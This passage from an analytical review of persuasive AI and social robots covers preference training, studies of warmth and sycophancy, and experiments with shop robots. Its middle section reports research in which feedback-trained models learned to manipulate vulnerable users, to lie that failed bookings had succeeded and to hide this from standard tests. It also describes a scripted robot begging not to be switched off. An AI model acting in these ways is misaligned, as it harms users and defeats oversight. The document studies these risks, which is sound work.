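Vonschallen and colleagues built their Knowledge-based Persuasion Model on this idea. Despite its name it is a theory and not a piece of software. It proposes that what an artificial agent knows shapes how it tries to persuade, and that this in turn shapes how people see the message and the agent, and so whether they change their minds. It sorts the agent's knowledge into three kinds:

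- Self-knowledge covers the agent's role, personality and abilities. The shop robot might have instructions that it is a friendly sales assistant and can't repair computers.
- User-knowledge covers the person: her preferences, what she said earlier and any estimate of her emotion.
- Context-knowledge covers the subject and the setting, such as prices, credit terms and the shop's opening hours. It also includes knowledge of persuasive tactics.

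To test the theory, the researchers had 113 people talk online to a text agent based on GPT-4. Each person divided up resources in tasks about fitness, nutrition and investment, and the agent then recommended a different division. Agents that knew more about the user or the context moved people further towards their recommendation. Self-knowledge, which the test represented as a more assertive and outgoing personality, made no clear difference, though the study may have been too small to detect one. Agents without context-knowledge sometimes made up facts.

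The agent knew how strongly each person tended to conform to others, which is similar to a salesperson knowing which customers find it hard to say no. It had no information about their emotions. The test therefore supports the general claim that knowing a person helps an agent persuade them, but it does not show how much an emotion estimate would add.

In the same group's earlier experiment, *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots*, 12 people talked to a Pepper robot running on GPT-4 Turbo. They divided 100 Swiss francs among three invented charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five kinds of ingredient. Pepper's instructions were to argue for whichever option the person had given the least, and to keep to that position. Its goal therefore did not depend on which option was best, and the language model supplied reasons for whatever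 it had to recommend.

People followed 22 of Pepper's 36 suggestions. They followed those about food most often (9 of 12) and those about charity least often (6 of 12), and their general attitudes to the topics did not change. One participant called the robot unpersuasive because it was too robotic, yet followed all three of its suggestions. Pepper complimented people whether or not they agreed with it.

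The researchers also varied Pepper's clothes and whether its instructions described it as a formally dressed adviser. People followed 9 of 12 suggestions when it wore a jacket and glasses and had this description, 7 of 12 when it wore them without the description, and 6 of 12 when it wore neither. With four people in each group, these differences may be due to chance. No group reconsidered its choices without hearing from Pepper, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Pepper received no camera images, so it could not respond to faces. Every participant thought it would have been more persuasive if it had known more about them.

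### Training a model on what people prefer

Instructions work within the habits a model picked up in training, and developers can change those habits. A company can train a model on its own sales conversations, as the makers of the online sales agent Javo did. It can also train the model on which replies people prefer.

In the usual version, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Software then learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts their choices:

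P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a reply that is one point ahead has a 73% chance. The developer then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − *β* × (distance from the original model)

The model should produce more of what people chose without otherwise changing much, and *β* sets how strongly the training limits that change. Neither formula contains a term for truth or for the person's interests, so these count only if the people who compared the replies noticed them and cared about them.

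Customers are much more likely to press a thumbs-up button than to compare pairs of replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a method that works with ratings of single replies. It trains the model to give more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down. The developer then collects ratings of the new model and repeats the process. A shop could use purchases in place of the thumbs-up.

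### How a model can learn to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested what this kind of training does when users reward bad behaviour. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. At first, all of these simulated users tended to give a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. Although nobody had instructed the model to manipulate anyone, within a few rounds it was encouraging users to go ahead.

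Then the researchers made only 2% of the users vulnerable in this way. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and gave everyone else sensible advice. The training rewards this because a model earns the most approval by treating the two groups differently. The result held even when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible, so the model could use other cues to tell them apart.

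In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. When the researchers removed training conversations that another model judged harmful, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

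Such behaviour is hard to detect from outside. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, this almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user.

Real people may not behave like these simulated users, but Williams and colleagues argue that only a small share of real users would have to reward harmful replies for the problem to arise. They cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people rating them. Williams and colleagues also got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably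 worse, so the experiments don't show a model gradually influencing someone's mood. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

A shop robot that learned from sales would be in a similar position, and it could use its emotion estimates to identify vulnerable customers. Even if its owner asked only for more sales, the program could learn that discouraged customers accept credit they can't afford, and the average customer would notice nothing odd.

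### Warmth and false beliefs

A shop might try to avoid this by training its robot only to sound kind, which has its own risks, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite a chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations, and asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers.

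The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, whereas anger and happiness had no clear effect. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers comfort and agrees. The equivalent in the laptop shop would be a discouraged customer who says she thinks the cheap laptop can run her video-editing software, when it can't.

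To check whether any retraining would have reduced accuracy in the same way, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm also reduced accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent than with training.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on a larger set of conversations from the same source, including a version that kept the replies in their original tone. Models trained on that version often got worse by at least as much as those trained on the warm version. Llama's accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either version. They conclude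 that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

This weakens the case against warmth in small models, but it doesn't explain why cold training did not harm Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models. Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that constant warmth makes models less honest. They made a second, better-matched training set in two versions, one warm throughout and one with a tone suited to each task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. They then tested honesty by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. All three models became less honest after the warm training and scored lower than the same models trained on the varied tone (27% against 42% for Llama). In another small experiment, rewarding a model directly for empathy also made it less honest and worse at recalling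 facts.

The two studies differ on how a user's emotions affect a model. Shi and colleagues found that adding an emotional remark to a question made models more honest on their test and slightly less likely to agree with the user, but worsened their medical reasoning in five of six cases. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding about sad users is therefore less certain than their finding that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy.

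None of these experiments used the strongest models of 2026, and there is some reason to expect those to do better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which larger size and training in reasoning reduced sycophancy, while training models to suit human preferences increased it. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, blames a loop in which preference training and single-score tests both reward warmth even when a reply has little substance.

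Shi and colleagues also tried instructions that asked for warmth about feelings and directness about facts. With GPT-4o-mini, an instruction to be warm all the time cut accuracy on trivia questions from 73% to 62%, while asking for warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave the best trivia score of any instruction they tried. A shop robot could do the same by sympathising with a tired customer and then stating plainly what the laptop can't do. It would still need another safeguard against agreeing with her mistakes, because even with the best of these instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a test designed to invite it.

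## How people respond to simulated empathy, and whether it persuades them

The laptop shop robot's extra sales came from an invented assumption that sympathy doubles the share of sad customers who buy. Studies of how real people respond to a robot's sympathy have had conflicting results, partly because some robots adapted to each person's emotion while others gave everyone the same emotional performance.

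### Why sympathy might persuade

People readily anthropomorphise robots, attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to them. They also follow social rules with machines they know are machines. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, explain this with Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's media equation theory. On this theory, a few social cues, such as using language or doing a job people usually do, are enough to trigger an automatic social response. A customer may answer a robot's question because silence feels rude, even if she knows nobody would be offended.

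Ordinary social influence can then work on her too. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* lists psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocity, commitment, social proof (the example of other people), authority, liking and scarcity. A sympathetic robot mainly draws on liking and reciprocity.

Simulated empathy seems to make machines more likeable. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), researchers varied how much affective and cognitive empathy a language model showed. People rated the model as warmer when it showed a medium amount of affective empathy than when it showed very little. But people don't always do what a likeable robot asks. In *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots*, Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos (2022) describe an experiment in which a robot's expressions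 of goodwill encouraged people, but how much they liked or believed the robot did not predict whether they complied.

Three of the health studies reviewed by Xu and colleagues used reciprocity, the feeling that one favour deserves another. In one, the robot asked people to do a small task, such as returning books, and then offered exercise instructions in return. In a shop, the robot's favour could be a few minutes of patient listening, after which a customer might feel awkward about leaving without buying anything.

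Sympathy may also increase trust, which in this research means being willing to rely on something that could let you down. Some of that trust is a judgement about how reliable the robot is, and some is feeling at ease with it. A kind voice can put a customer at ease without giving her any evidence that the robot knows about laptops.

A customer may also tell an empathetic robot more about herself. Buracchio and colleagues cite an experiment by Birmingham, Perez and Matarić in which people shared more with a robot that responded emotionally, and found its statements more credible, than with one that only showed it understood. This sharing, which psychologists call self-disclosure, helps a seller because the customer feels closer to the robot and the robot gets information it can use. For example, if she explains that her old laptop broke a week before a deadline, the robot can infer that she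 can't wait for the January sales.

Finally, she may weigh the robot's arguments less carefully. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory of persuasion, people who are able and motivated to think about a message judge it by its arguments (the central route). Otherwise, they rely on cues such as how friendly the speaker is (the peripheral route). A customer who is discouraged after a long afternoon may have little energy to compare credit terms, so the robot's manner could influence her more. None of the robot experiments described below measured how carefully people weighed what they heard.

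Most of these routes don't require the robot to read emotions. A robot that is pleasant to everyone can be likeable, do favours and encourage people to confide in it. Reading emotions should help mainly when the right response differs from person to person, or when the robot needs to detect who is too tired to argue.

### What works against it

People who feel pressured into a choice may resist, which psychologists call reactance. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a more human-like persuader provoked more reactance. A human-like robot can therefore work against a seller, because people feel more pressure from something that seems to have intentions than from a printed advertisement.

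Suspicion is another obstacle to persuasion. In the goodwill experiment, one participant said it was nice that the robot showed goodwill but wasn't sure it was sincere. A customer in a shop has more reason to wonder, because she knows the seller put the robot there.

Sympathy can also fail when it doesn't suit the situation. Buracchio and colleagues cite work by Cramer and colleagues in which an emotional response that seemed out of place damaged the interaction. Any robot that relies on an imperfect detector risks responding this way. A third of the customers whom the shop's detector flagged as sad were not sad, and some of them might be confused by a robot's attempt to console them.

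A robot's display of emotion can reduce trust even when the robot hasn't misread the person's feelings. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* cites an experiment in which people played a cooperative game that involved entrusting coins to a robot. They trusted and cooperated with an emotional robot less than with a neutral one.

### The Turin experiment

Buracchio and colleagues tested a NAO robot that either matched its replies to students' emotions or stayed neutral. The robot interviewed each student for 15 to 20 minutes about how they studied, talking as if it were a fellow student with its own exams. It also cited research in favour of sleeping seven to nine hours a night and drinking no more than two to four cups of coffee a day. Before and after the conversation, the students rated their agreement with six statements on a seven-point scale, with unrelated questions mixed in to hide the purpose.

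For the students who got matched replies, the system worked as follows:

1. It recorded the student's answer, and Google's speech recogniser turned it into text.
2. DeepL, a translation service, translated the text into English.
3. A program called DEGARI 2.0 looked for words associated with emotions and picked the main emotion. The eight basic options were joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation.
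4. NAO spoke the next line of its script in the version written for that emotion.
5. Its eyes changed to a matching colour, such as blue for sadness.

The researchers had prepared eight versions of each line with ChatGPT 3.5 and checked their emotional tone with DEGARI. They had tried generating replies during the conversation, but this took more than ten seconds and often changed the meaning. The other students heard one neutral version of each line from a NAO with its eye lights off.

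Of the 42 students, 27 got matched replies and 15 got neutral ones. The researchers dropped five of the 27 interviews because of technical failures and three because NAO had matched the student's emotions too poorly. That left 19 students to compare with all 15 in the neutral group.

Matching had no reliable effect on what the students believed. The researchers report one significant change, a rise from 2.9 to 3.6 in the matched group's agreement that moderate coffee drinking can help exam results. But they give a p-value of 0.158 for this change, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

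The students' behaviour gave no clearer sign of persuasion. When the researchers offered them a drink, 54% of the matched group and 27% of the neutral group chose one with caffeine, a difference that could be due to chance. NAO had also recommended drinking coffee in moderation, so neither choice would clearly show that it had persuaded them.

One answer does hint at an effect. When asked whether they would change how they studied, eight of the 27 students who received matched replies said they would, and none of the other 15 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. But this was one of many comparisons, the students were answering the people who had just run the experiment, and nobody checked later whether they had changed how they studied.

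Matching did improve the students' opinions of NAO. The matching group gave it an average of 29.1 for emotional responsiveness, compared with 22.3 from the neutral group, and 19.4 for understanding and trust, compared with 15.5.

### How much the Turin result can show

Several of the printed p-values don't fit the rest of the statistics. A *t*-value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Together with the number of people, it determines the p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the matching had no effect. With 34 students, the *t*-values give these results:

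| Measure | *t* | Printed p | p calculated from *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate coffee helps exam results | 0.49 | 0.158 | 0.63 |
| NAO has desires and intentions | 1.16 | 0.048 | 0.25 |
| NAO can know and learn things | 2.12 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| NAO shows understanding and inspires trust | 2.46 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| NAO responds to emotions | 3.43 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

After this check, the results still support the gains in perceived empathy and trust, though the evidence for trust is weaker than it looked. They no longer support the claim that students attributed more intentions to the matched NAO. The numbers also show other signs of error. For example, the neutral group's answers to one of NAO's lines had an average emotion score of 0.5, on a scale that starts at 1.

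The lack of persuasion is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the groups were so small. The smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. For groups of 19 and 15, this gives 0.97, or about one standard deviation. On the coffee statement, that would be around one and a half points out of seven, which is a lot to expect from a single chat with a small robot. If matching moved opinions by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would miss the effect about six times in seven.

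Much smaller effects would matter to a shop. Doubling sales to sad customers from 6% to 12% is an effect of only about 0.2 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 350 sad customers in each group to detect it reliably. The Turin result therefore rules out a dramatic effect on opinions, but the study could easily have missed a commercially valuable one.

Dropping the three poorly matched interviews also affects the results. Three people labelled the emotions in each student's answers, and NAO scored a full point when its label agreed with theirs and half a point when it picked a neighbouring emotion. The researchers kept only interviews that scored at least 75%. One of the students they dropped had complained that the robot didn't fully understand the answers. The empathy ratings therefore describe how people respond when the robot reads their emotions well. A shop robot's sales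 also depend on the customers it misreads.

The neutral group had no such filter, so the two groups may have differed in more than NAO's behaviour. Replies are easier to match to students' feelings when students state them plainly, and these students may also be more willing to credit a robot with empathy. The filter makes the lack of persuasion a little more telling, because even well-matched replies had no clear effect.

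Some of NAO's lines may have undermined its message. It was meant to persuade students that two to four cups of coffee a day could help them, but in one emotional reply it called the idea of consuming caffeine disgusting. A robot that adapts its tone can end up changing its content too, and it may give up its argument when it agrees with someone's feelings.

### Trust in a robot that also helps more

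A pilot study with the robot Misty II, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), found a larger gain in trust. People at a Canadian university worked with Misty to solve a mystery. They first asked Misty yes-or-no questions to work out which of 24 suspects had taken a missing robot. Then they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location, which Misty didn't know either. No human operator secretly controlled the conversation.

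The Misty robot offered some participants encouragement and help when its software inferred that they were frustrated or stuck, while for others it mostly answered questions. People who worked with the responsive robot gave it an average of 67 out of 100 for trust, against 39 for the neutral one. They also got 66% of the tasks right, compared with 60% in the neutral group, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

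Some of the extra trust in the responsive Misty may have been deserved, even if its sympathy did not improve results, because it also gave more help. Its guidance was useful in 84% of exchanges, against 68% for the neutral robot, and it offered its own reasoning three times as often.

Little of the empathy was a response to detected frustration. The software detected frustration less than once per session on average, but Misty expressed empathy in 13% of exchanges, or about four times per session. The robot may have been responding to hesitation or difficulty, or using a generally kind tone. Comparing it with a version that expressed the same amount of empathy at random moments would show how much the timing mattered.

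These figures also leave out five of the 29 participants, because Misty's speech recognition failed in more than 60% of their exchanges. After adjusting for people's existing attitudes to robots, Heron and Lau estimated that the responsive behaviour raised trust by 15 points. With all 29 people included, the estimate fell to 7 points, and the range of plausible values included zero. Sympathy may do little to raise trust in a robot that keeps mishearing people, and mishearing would be more common in a noisy shop than in the quiet room where the study took place.

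### Robots that got people to comply

Other experiments did change what people did, at least for a few minutes. *Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User* (Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a robot could get more help by adapting to a person's mood. The robot, EDDIE, was an expressive head with human eyes and lips, a lizard's ears and a cockatoo's crest. It played a game with each of 84 people, trying to guess who they were thinking of. Afterwards it praised them, told them the experiment was over and asked whether they would stay to label some pictures.

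The task was deliberately dull. People typed the name of the object in each picture, such as a door or a window, and the pictures began to repeat after 38. They could refuse to start, or stop at any time after the first five. The measure of helpfulness was how many pictures they labelled, up to 80.

The researchers varied two kinds of adaptation. In some groups EDDIE opened with "How are you?" and replied "Me too" to the person's answer, while in another it replied "OK". In some groups it also shifted its facial expressions and tone of voice towards the person's mood during the game.

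| EDDIE's small talk | Face and voice adapted to mood? | Average pictures labelled |
|---|---|---|
| "Me too" | Yes | 53.3 |
| "Me too" | No | 48.6 |
| None | Yes | 34.6 |
| "OK" | No | 32.4 |

"Me too" had a statistically significant effect, while adapting the face and voice did not. The fairest test of "Me too" compares it with "OK" when nothing else differed. That difference (48.6 against 32.4) is large but could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The group with only an adapted face and voice had no small talk, so its result is harder to compare with the others.

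EDDIE had no emotion-recognition software. People rated their own mood on a form before the game, and an operator triggered the robot's replies during the small talk. Of the 43 people who heard "Me too", 36 had said they were in a good mood, but the reply would have suited the other seven equally well. A robot could therefore have said it to everyone and got the same benefit without a camera or microphone.

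It isn't clear why saying "Me too" worked. Kühnlenz and colleagues expected people to help more if they felt similar to the robot as well as sympathetic towards it, but they did not measure whether people felt similar to EDDIE. People in all four groups reported about the same sympathy for it, so sympathy can't explain the difference. Those who heard "Me too" found the robot more human-like, but the people who found it most human-like were not the ones who helped most. Another possibility is that "OK" seemed a rude reply to someone who had just said how they felt, and this made people less inclined to help.

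A robot's direct plea persuaded some people even when the robot had been impersonal until then. In an experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 85 people spent about ten minutes with the robot NAO, planning a week's activities and answering questions about their preferences. NAO was friendly with half of them, joking and talking about its own likes and dislikes, and was polite and businesslike with the rest. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked.

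For about half the people in each group, NAO begged not to be switched off, saying it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off despite the plea hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who switched it off without hearing one.

An operator triggered NAO's scripted lines, and the robot didn't read anyone's emotions. Everyone in the pleading condition heard the same plea, and most switched the robot off anyway. Of those who left it on, some said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong.

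The friendly conversation made NAO more likeable, but it did not make people significantly more likely to leave the robot on. Among those who heard the plea and still switched it off, people who had talked to the businesslike NAO hesitated for an average of 14.4 seconds, compared with 6.2 for those who had the friendly conversation. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that a sudden display of fear clashed with how the robot had behaved before. Individual times varied widely, so a few very slow people probably account for much of the longer average. Still, the result goes against the idea that a robot must build a warm relationship before an emotional appeal can work. Some companion apps also make emotional appeals when a user tries to say goodbye, as a later section describes.

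Liu and colleagues list the persuasive strategies researchers have tested with robots, including emotional appeals, logical appeals, peer pressure and returning favours. More than half of these strategies had at least a marginal positive effect on compliance, but few researchers had repeated one another's experiments.

Children may be easier to influence. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, 22 children aged 6 to 11 designed a necklace with QTRobot, a small humanoid with a screen for a face. Each time a child picked a bead, the robot looked happy or sad. The children kept the bead after a happy reaction or swapped it after a sad one in 241 of 264 trials (91%). The experimenters had set which emotion the robot would show in each trial, so its reactions didn't reflect any preference about beads.

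Using the robot's face and body together made no difference compared with using either alone, but so many children already followed the robot that there was little room for improvement. The children may also have thought that following it was the point of the game, because they were supposed to be making the necklace together and the robot gave no other feedback. Even so, a toy shop could use a robot that looked sad whenever a child picked the cheaper toy.

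Robots can gain compliance through criticism as well as kindness. Liu and colleagues found several studies in which negative feedback made people comply more, and one of the exercise robots reviewed by Xu and colleagues asked people, "Can you even make it?" A program that learned only from which responses worked could therefore end up scolding some customers and comforting others.

### How few studies test adaptation

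The experiments above tested different abilities:

| Study | Did it read emotion? | What did it display? | Did it adapt to the person's emotion? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buracchio and colleagues | Yes, from words | Emotional replies and eye colours | Yes | More perceived empathy and trust, no clear persuasion |
| Heron and Lau | Yes, from the conversation | Encouragement and sympathy | Yes, while also giving more help | More trust, no clear gain in accuracy |
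| Kühnlenz and colleagues | No, people reported their mood | "Me too", facial expressions and tone of voice | Yes | More help after "Me too", no clear effect of face and voice |
| Horstmann and colleagues | No | A frightened plea | No | More people left the robot on |
| *Emotionally Expressive Robots* | No | Happiness or sadness | No | Children usually followed the robot's reaction |

In the two studies where software read people's emotions, people thought better of the robot, but the researchers found no clear change in their opinions or how well they performed. The studies that did find a change in behaviour used a fixed performance or a reply that suited almost any mood. Together, the studies suggest that showing emotion can get people to comply with small requests. They don't show that reading emotion makes a robot more persuasive, which is the ability a shop would be paying for if it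 bought the cameras and software.

Reviews of the wider field show the same gap. Liu and colleagues examined 60 experiments on persuasive robots published up to 2019 and sorted the features tested into five groups: the robot's physical form, its ways of interacting, its character, its persuasive strategies and the setting. Adapting to a person's emotion was not one of the groups. The review left out technical papers on how robots adapt to users, so it may have missed some relevant work. Few of the experiments it covers could have detected a modest effect, and 32 of the 60 had fewer than 20 participants.

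The health studies reviewed by Xu and colleagues are more recent, but they don't fill the gap. In nine of the 39 studies, the robot tailored its persuasion to the person. Xu and colleagues list age, past behaviour, motivation and preferences among the information it used, but not emotion. In five studies the robot showed empathy, for example by reassuring people who had failed at an exercise or showing concern when they were tired. Xu and colleagues count this as building a bond, separate from tailoring the message.

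In 26 of the 39 studies, researchers measured behaviour by observing people, filming them or using sensors, recording for example how much water they drank or how many exercises they completed. The bigger weakness is that most studies were short. Of the 38 carried out in laboratories or in places such as homes and gyms, 25 consisted of a single session. Liu and colleagues found only two long-term experiments in the older set, lasting six weeks and six months.

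Short studies may overestimate a robot's influence because most participants have never talked to one before. Liu and colleagues note that this novelty wears off quickly and that people's attitudes then change. A single session can still be a reasonable guide to how customers respond in a shop, where many meet the robot only once. It is a much weaker guide to how people respond to a robot at home, where its owner might tire of its sympathy within a week or come to depend on it over several months.

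## Robots that sell in shops

A customer has to notice a shop, stop, talk to someone, choose a product and pay. A robot that helps with one of these steps may not help with the next. Much of the field evidence comes from trials in Japanese shops. The robots had no software for reading emotions, so the trials mainly show what a shop can expect from a robot without it.

### Getting people to stop

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tracked customers at a bedding shop for 12 days. On four days the shop had no robot. On another four, Sota, a 28-centimetre humanoid with a childlike face, stood at the entrance. On the remaining four, Sota stood on a white display stand with a sample pillow in front of it. Software transcribed what people said, a GPT-4 model wrote Sota's replies and a synthetic voice spoke them. The system had no step for estimating how anyone felt.

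The researchers counted groups on video, so a family counts once. Out of every 10,000 groups that passed the shop:

| | No robot | Robot | Robot on stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 73 | 150 | 248 |
| Stopped, adults only | 56 | 37 | 44 |
| Spoke to a clerk who approached them | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| Went inside | 23 | 30 | 23 |
| Had a guided try-out or explanation | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| Bought something | 8.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

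Sota doubled the number of groups that stopped, and the stand more than tripled it, but purchases didn't rise. Most of the extra attention came from children. Groups that included a child made up 23% of those that stopped on ordinary days, 73% with Sota and 82% with the stand. Fewer adults stopped without children on the days with Sota or the stand, perhaps because the children around the doorway put them off or because different people happened to pass.

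There were 17 purchases on ordinary days, 18 with Sota and 13 with the stand, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The numbers are also too small to rule out a useful gain, since sales would have had to roughly double for the experiment to detect it reliably. Among groups that stopped, the share that bought something fell from 11.6% on ordinary days to 5.5% with Sota and 2.6% with the stand, largely because the robot attracted so many people who were never going to buy bedding.

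### Why the attention did not become sales

Six members of staff gave the researchers their views afterwards, and one pointed out that "children don't buy beds" and said the robot would suit a shop that sold toys or learning products. The manager said the shop's bedding could cost 400,000 to 500,000 yen and that he didn't want more children coming in. Conversations with Sota tended to turn to pillows. Many visitors asked a question, touched the sample and left satisfied.

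The robot also interfered with the clerks' selling. Clerks didn't like to interrupt a customer who was talking to Sota, and they found it hard to tell when a conversation was over, because Sota sometimes paused before answering or misheard the question. Some waited until a child lost interest before speaking to the parents. There were 27 guided try-outs on the days without a robot and 20 in each of the other two conditions. That drop could be chance, but try-outs clearly didn't increase along with the number of people at the door.

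Song and colleagues suggest improving the handover by having Sota announce that a clerk is coming and giving the clerk a one-sentence summary of the conversation on a small screen. They also cite earlier work in which openly calling a clerk put customers off, so signaling the clerk with a light or a turn of the robot's head might work better.

Emotion recognition would have done little about the first of these problems, because correctly detecting a six-year-old's delight would not have persuaded her parents to buy a mattress.

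### Robots that approach customers

The French business school NEOMA (2026) describes a series of experiments in which its researcher Xingming Yang and her colleagues varied how close a robot came to shoppers, how much initiative it took and how independently it acted. People found an approaching robot more intrusive than a human salesperson who did the same. This made them less inclined to ask for advice and more inclined to leave. Having a salesperson nearby did not make the robot's approach feel less intrusive.

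People responded better to a robot that stayed in place or spoke only when spoken to. They were also more satisfied when they had a clear chance to decline. They most liked having a stationary robot with a human salesperson available if needed.

Human staff can be intrusive too. *Hailers*, a study of salespeople who wait near shop entrances, found that many customers feel uncomfortable because they expect a hard sell. Choi, Ki and Lee (2026), in *AI service robots in physical retail*, found that intrusive encounters often stress shoppers, and asked whether robots could reduce that stress. Shoppers may well find a robot that waits for a question less stressful than a salesperson who approaches them first.

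These findings limit what a shop can do with an emotion estimate. If a camera across the room labels someone as discouraged, the obvious response is to go over and help, which shoppers disliked. False alarms would extend this unwelcome help to people who didn't need any.

### Recommending bread

Once a customer is inside a shop, a robot can try to influence what she chooses. In *Influence of collaborative customer service by service robots and clerks*, Okafuji, Song and colleagues (2023) put a Sota robot in each of two Japanese bakeries for 15 days. Voice actors secretly spoke through the robots in a childlike voice and recommended five of the roughly 50 kinds of bread on sale. The robot worked alone in one bakery, while in the other the clerks repeated the robot's recommendations and chatted with it in front of customers.

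The robot that worked alone had no clear effect on sales. The five recommended breads made up 14.5% of items sold while it was operating and 15.5% at other times. In the bakery where clerks joined in, the share was 8.6% with the robot and 7.1% without it. This was about 70 extra recommended items over the trial, or roughly five a day, and customers may have bought them in place of other bread. Customers there also interacted with the robot about twice as often and rated it more trustworthy.

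The clerks may not have made the difference. Each arrangement was tested in only one bakery, and the researchers compared the robot's working hours with the early morning and evening, when people may want different bread. Directly comparing the changes in the two bakeries gives a borderline p-value of about 0.05. Still, a clerk's endorsement costs the shop almost nothing and could plausibly lead customers to take a small plastic robot's advice.

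A longer study found an effect on some customers that grew with familiarity. Song, Baba and colleagues (2024), in *New Comer in the Bakery Store*, placed Sota in an Osaka bakery every Friday and Saturday for six months, again with a voice actor speaking through it. It recommended six breads out of more than 50, at about 250 to 350 yen each. As customers left, a researcher asked them how often they visited, how many times they had met the robot and whether they had bought anything it recommended. The answers from 378 people gave these purchase rates:

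| How often they visited | First meeting | Two or three meetings | More meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 8.3% | 33.3% | 47.8% |
| Less often | 26.7% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| First visit | 22.9% | | |

The researchers think that regulars ignore the robot at first because they already know what they want, then become more willing to change their habits as they get to know it. Occasional customers have no such habits, but they see the robot too rarely to form a relationship with it. Regulars' opinions of the robot also started low and improved at each stage of getting to know it, contrary to the common worry that people lose interest in robots once the novelty wears off.

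Other explanations are possible because the researchers questioned different people at each stage. Regulars who found the robot annoying may have started coming on other days, leaving those who liked it to answer the later questionnaires. The 378 answers also came from seven groups of customers, so some groups were probably small.

The study had no period without the robot for comparison either. A customer who picked two kinds of bread at random from 50 would get at least one of the six recommended kinds about 23% of the time. The rates among first-time and occasional customers are close to that, so the robot may not have influenced them. The 47.8% among familiar regulars is harder to explain by chance, unless they bought a lot of bread.

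Staff noticed that the robot influenced children most. Children asked it what to choose, got their parents to buy what it recommended, and went back to tell it they had. Some parents left their children talking to the robot and took longer over their own shopping. One staff member said customers also seemed more comfortable asking the robot a quick question than asking her or her colleagues.

The voice actor could see the whole shop through a wide-angle camera and could improvise. She sometimes told returning customers that a bread was different from the one they had tried last time, and most of them bought it. She could also have softened her tone for customers who looked tired, but the researchers did not measure this. A shop that replaced her with software would save her wages but lose her judgement, and the bakery results don't show how much of the robot's success depended on that judgement.

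### Emotional and factual sales talk

Laboratory experiments have compared selling styles more directly. Hanschmann, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive LLM-Based Social Robots for Retail Sales Consultations*, tested two versions of a robot salesperson. NIM's *Emotional vs Rational Robot Shopping Assistants*, a summary from the German market research institute that took part, calls the robot Saleshat. Saleshat combined a Furhat head with OpenAI's GPT-4. The emotional version used words and facial expressions intended to make customers feel good. The rational version presented facts plainly.

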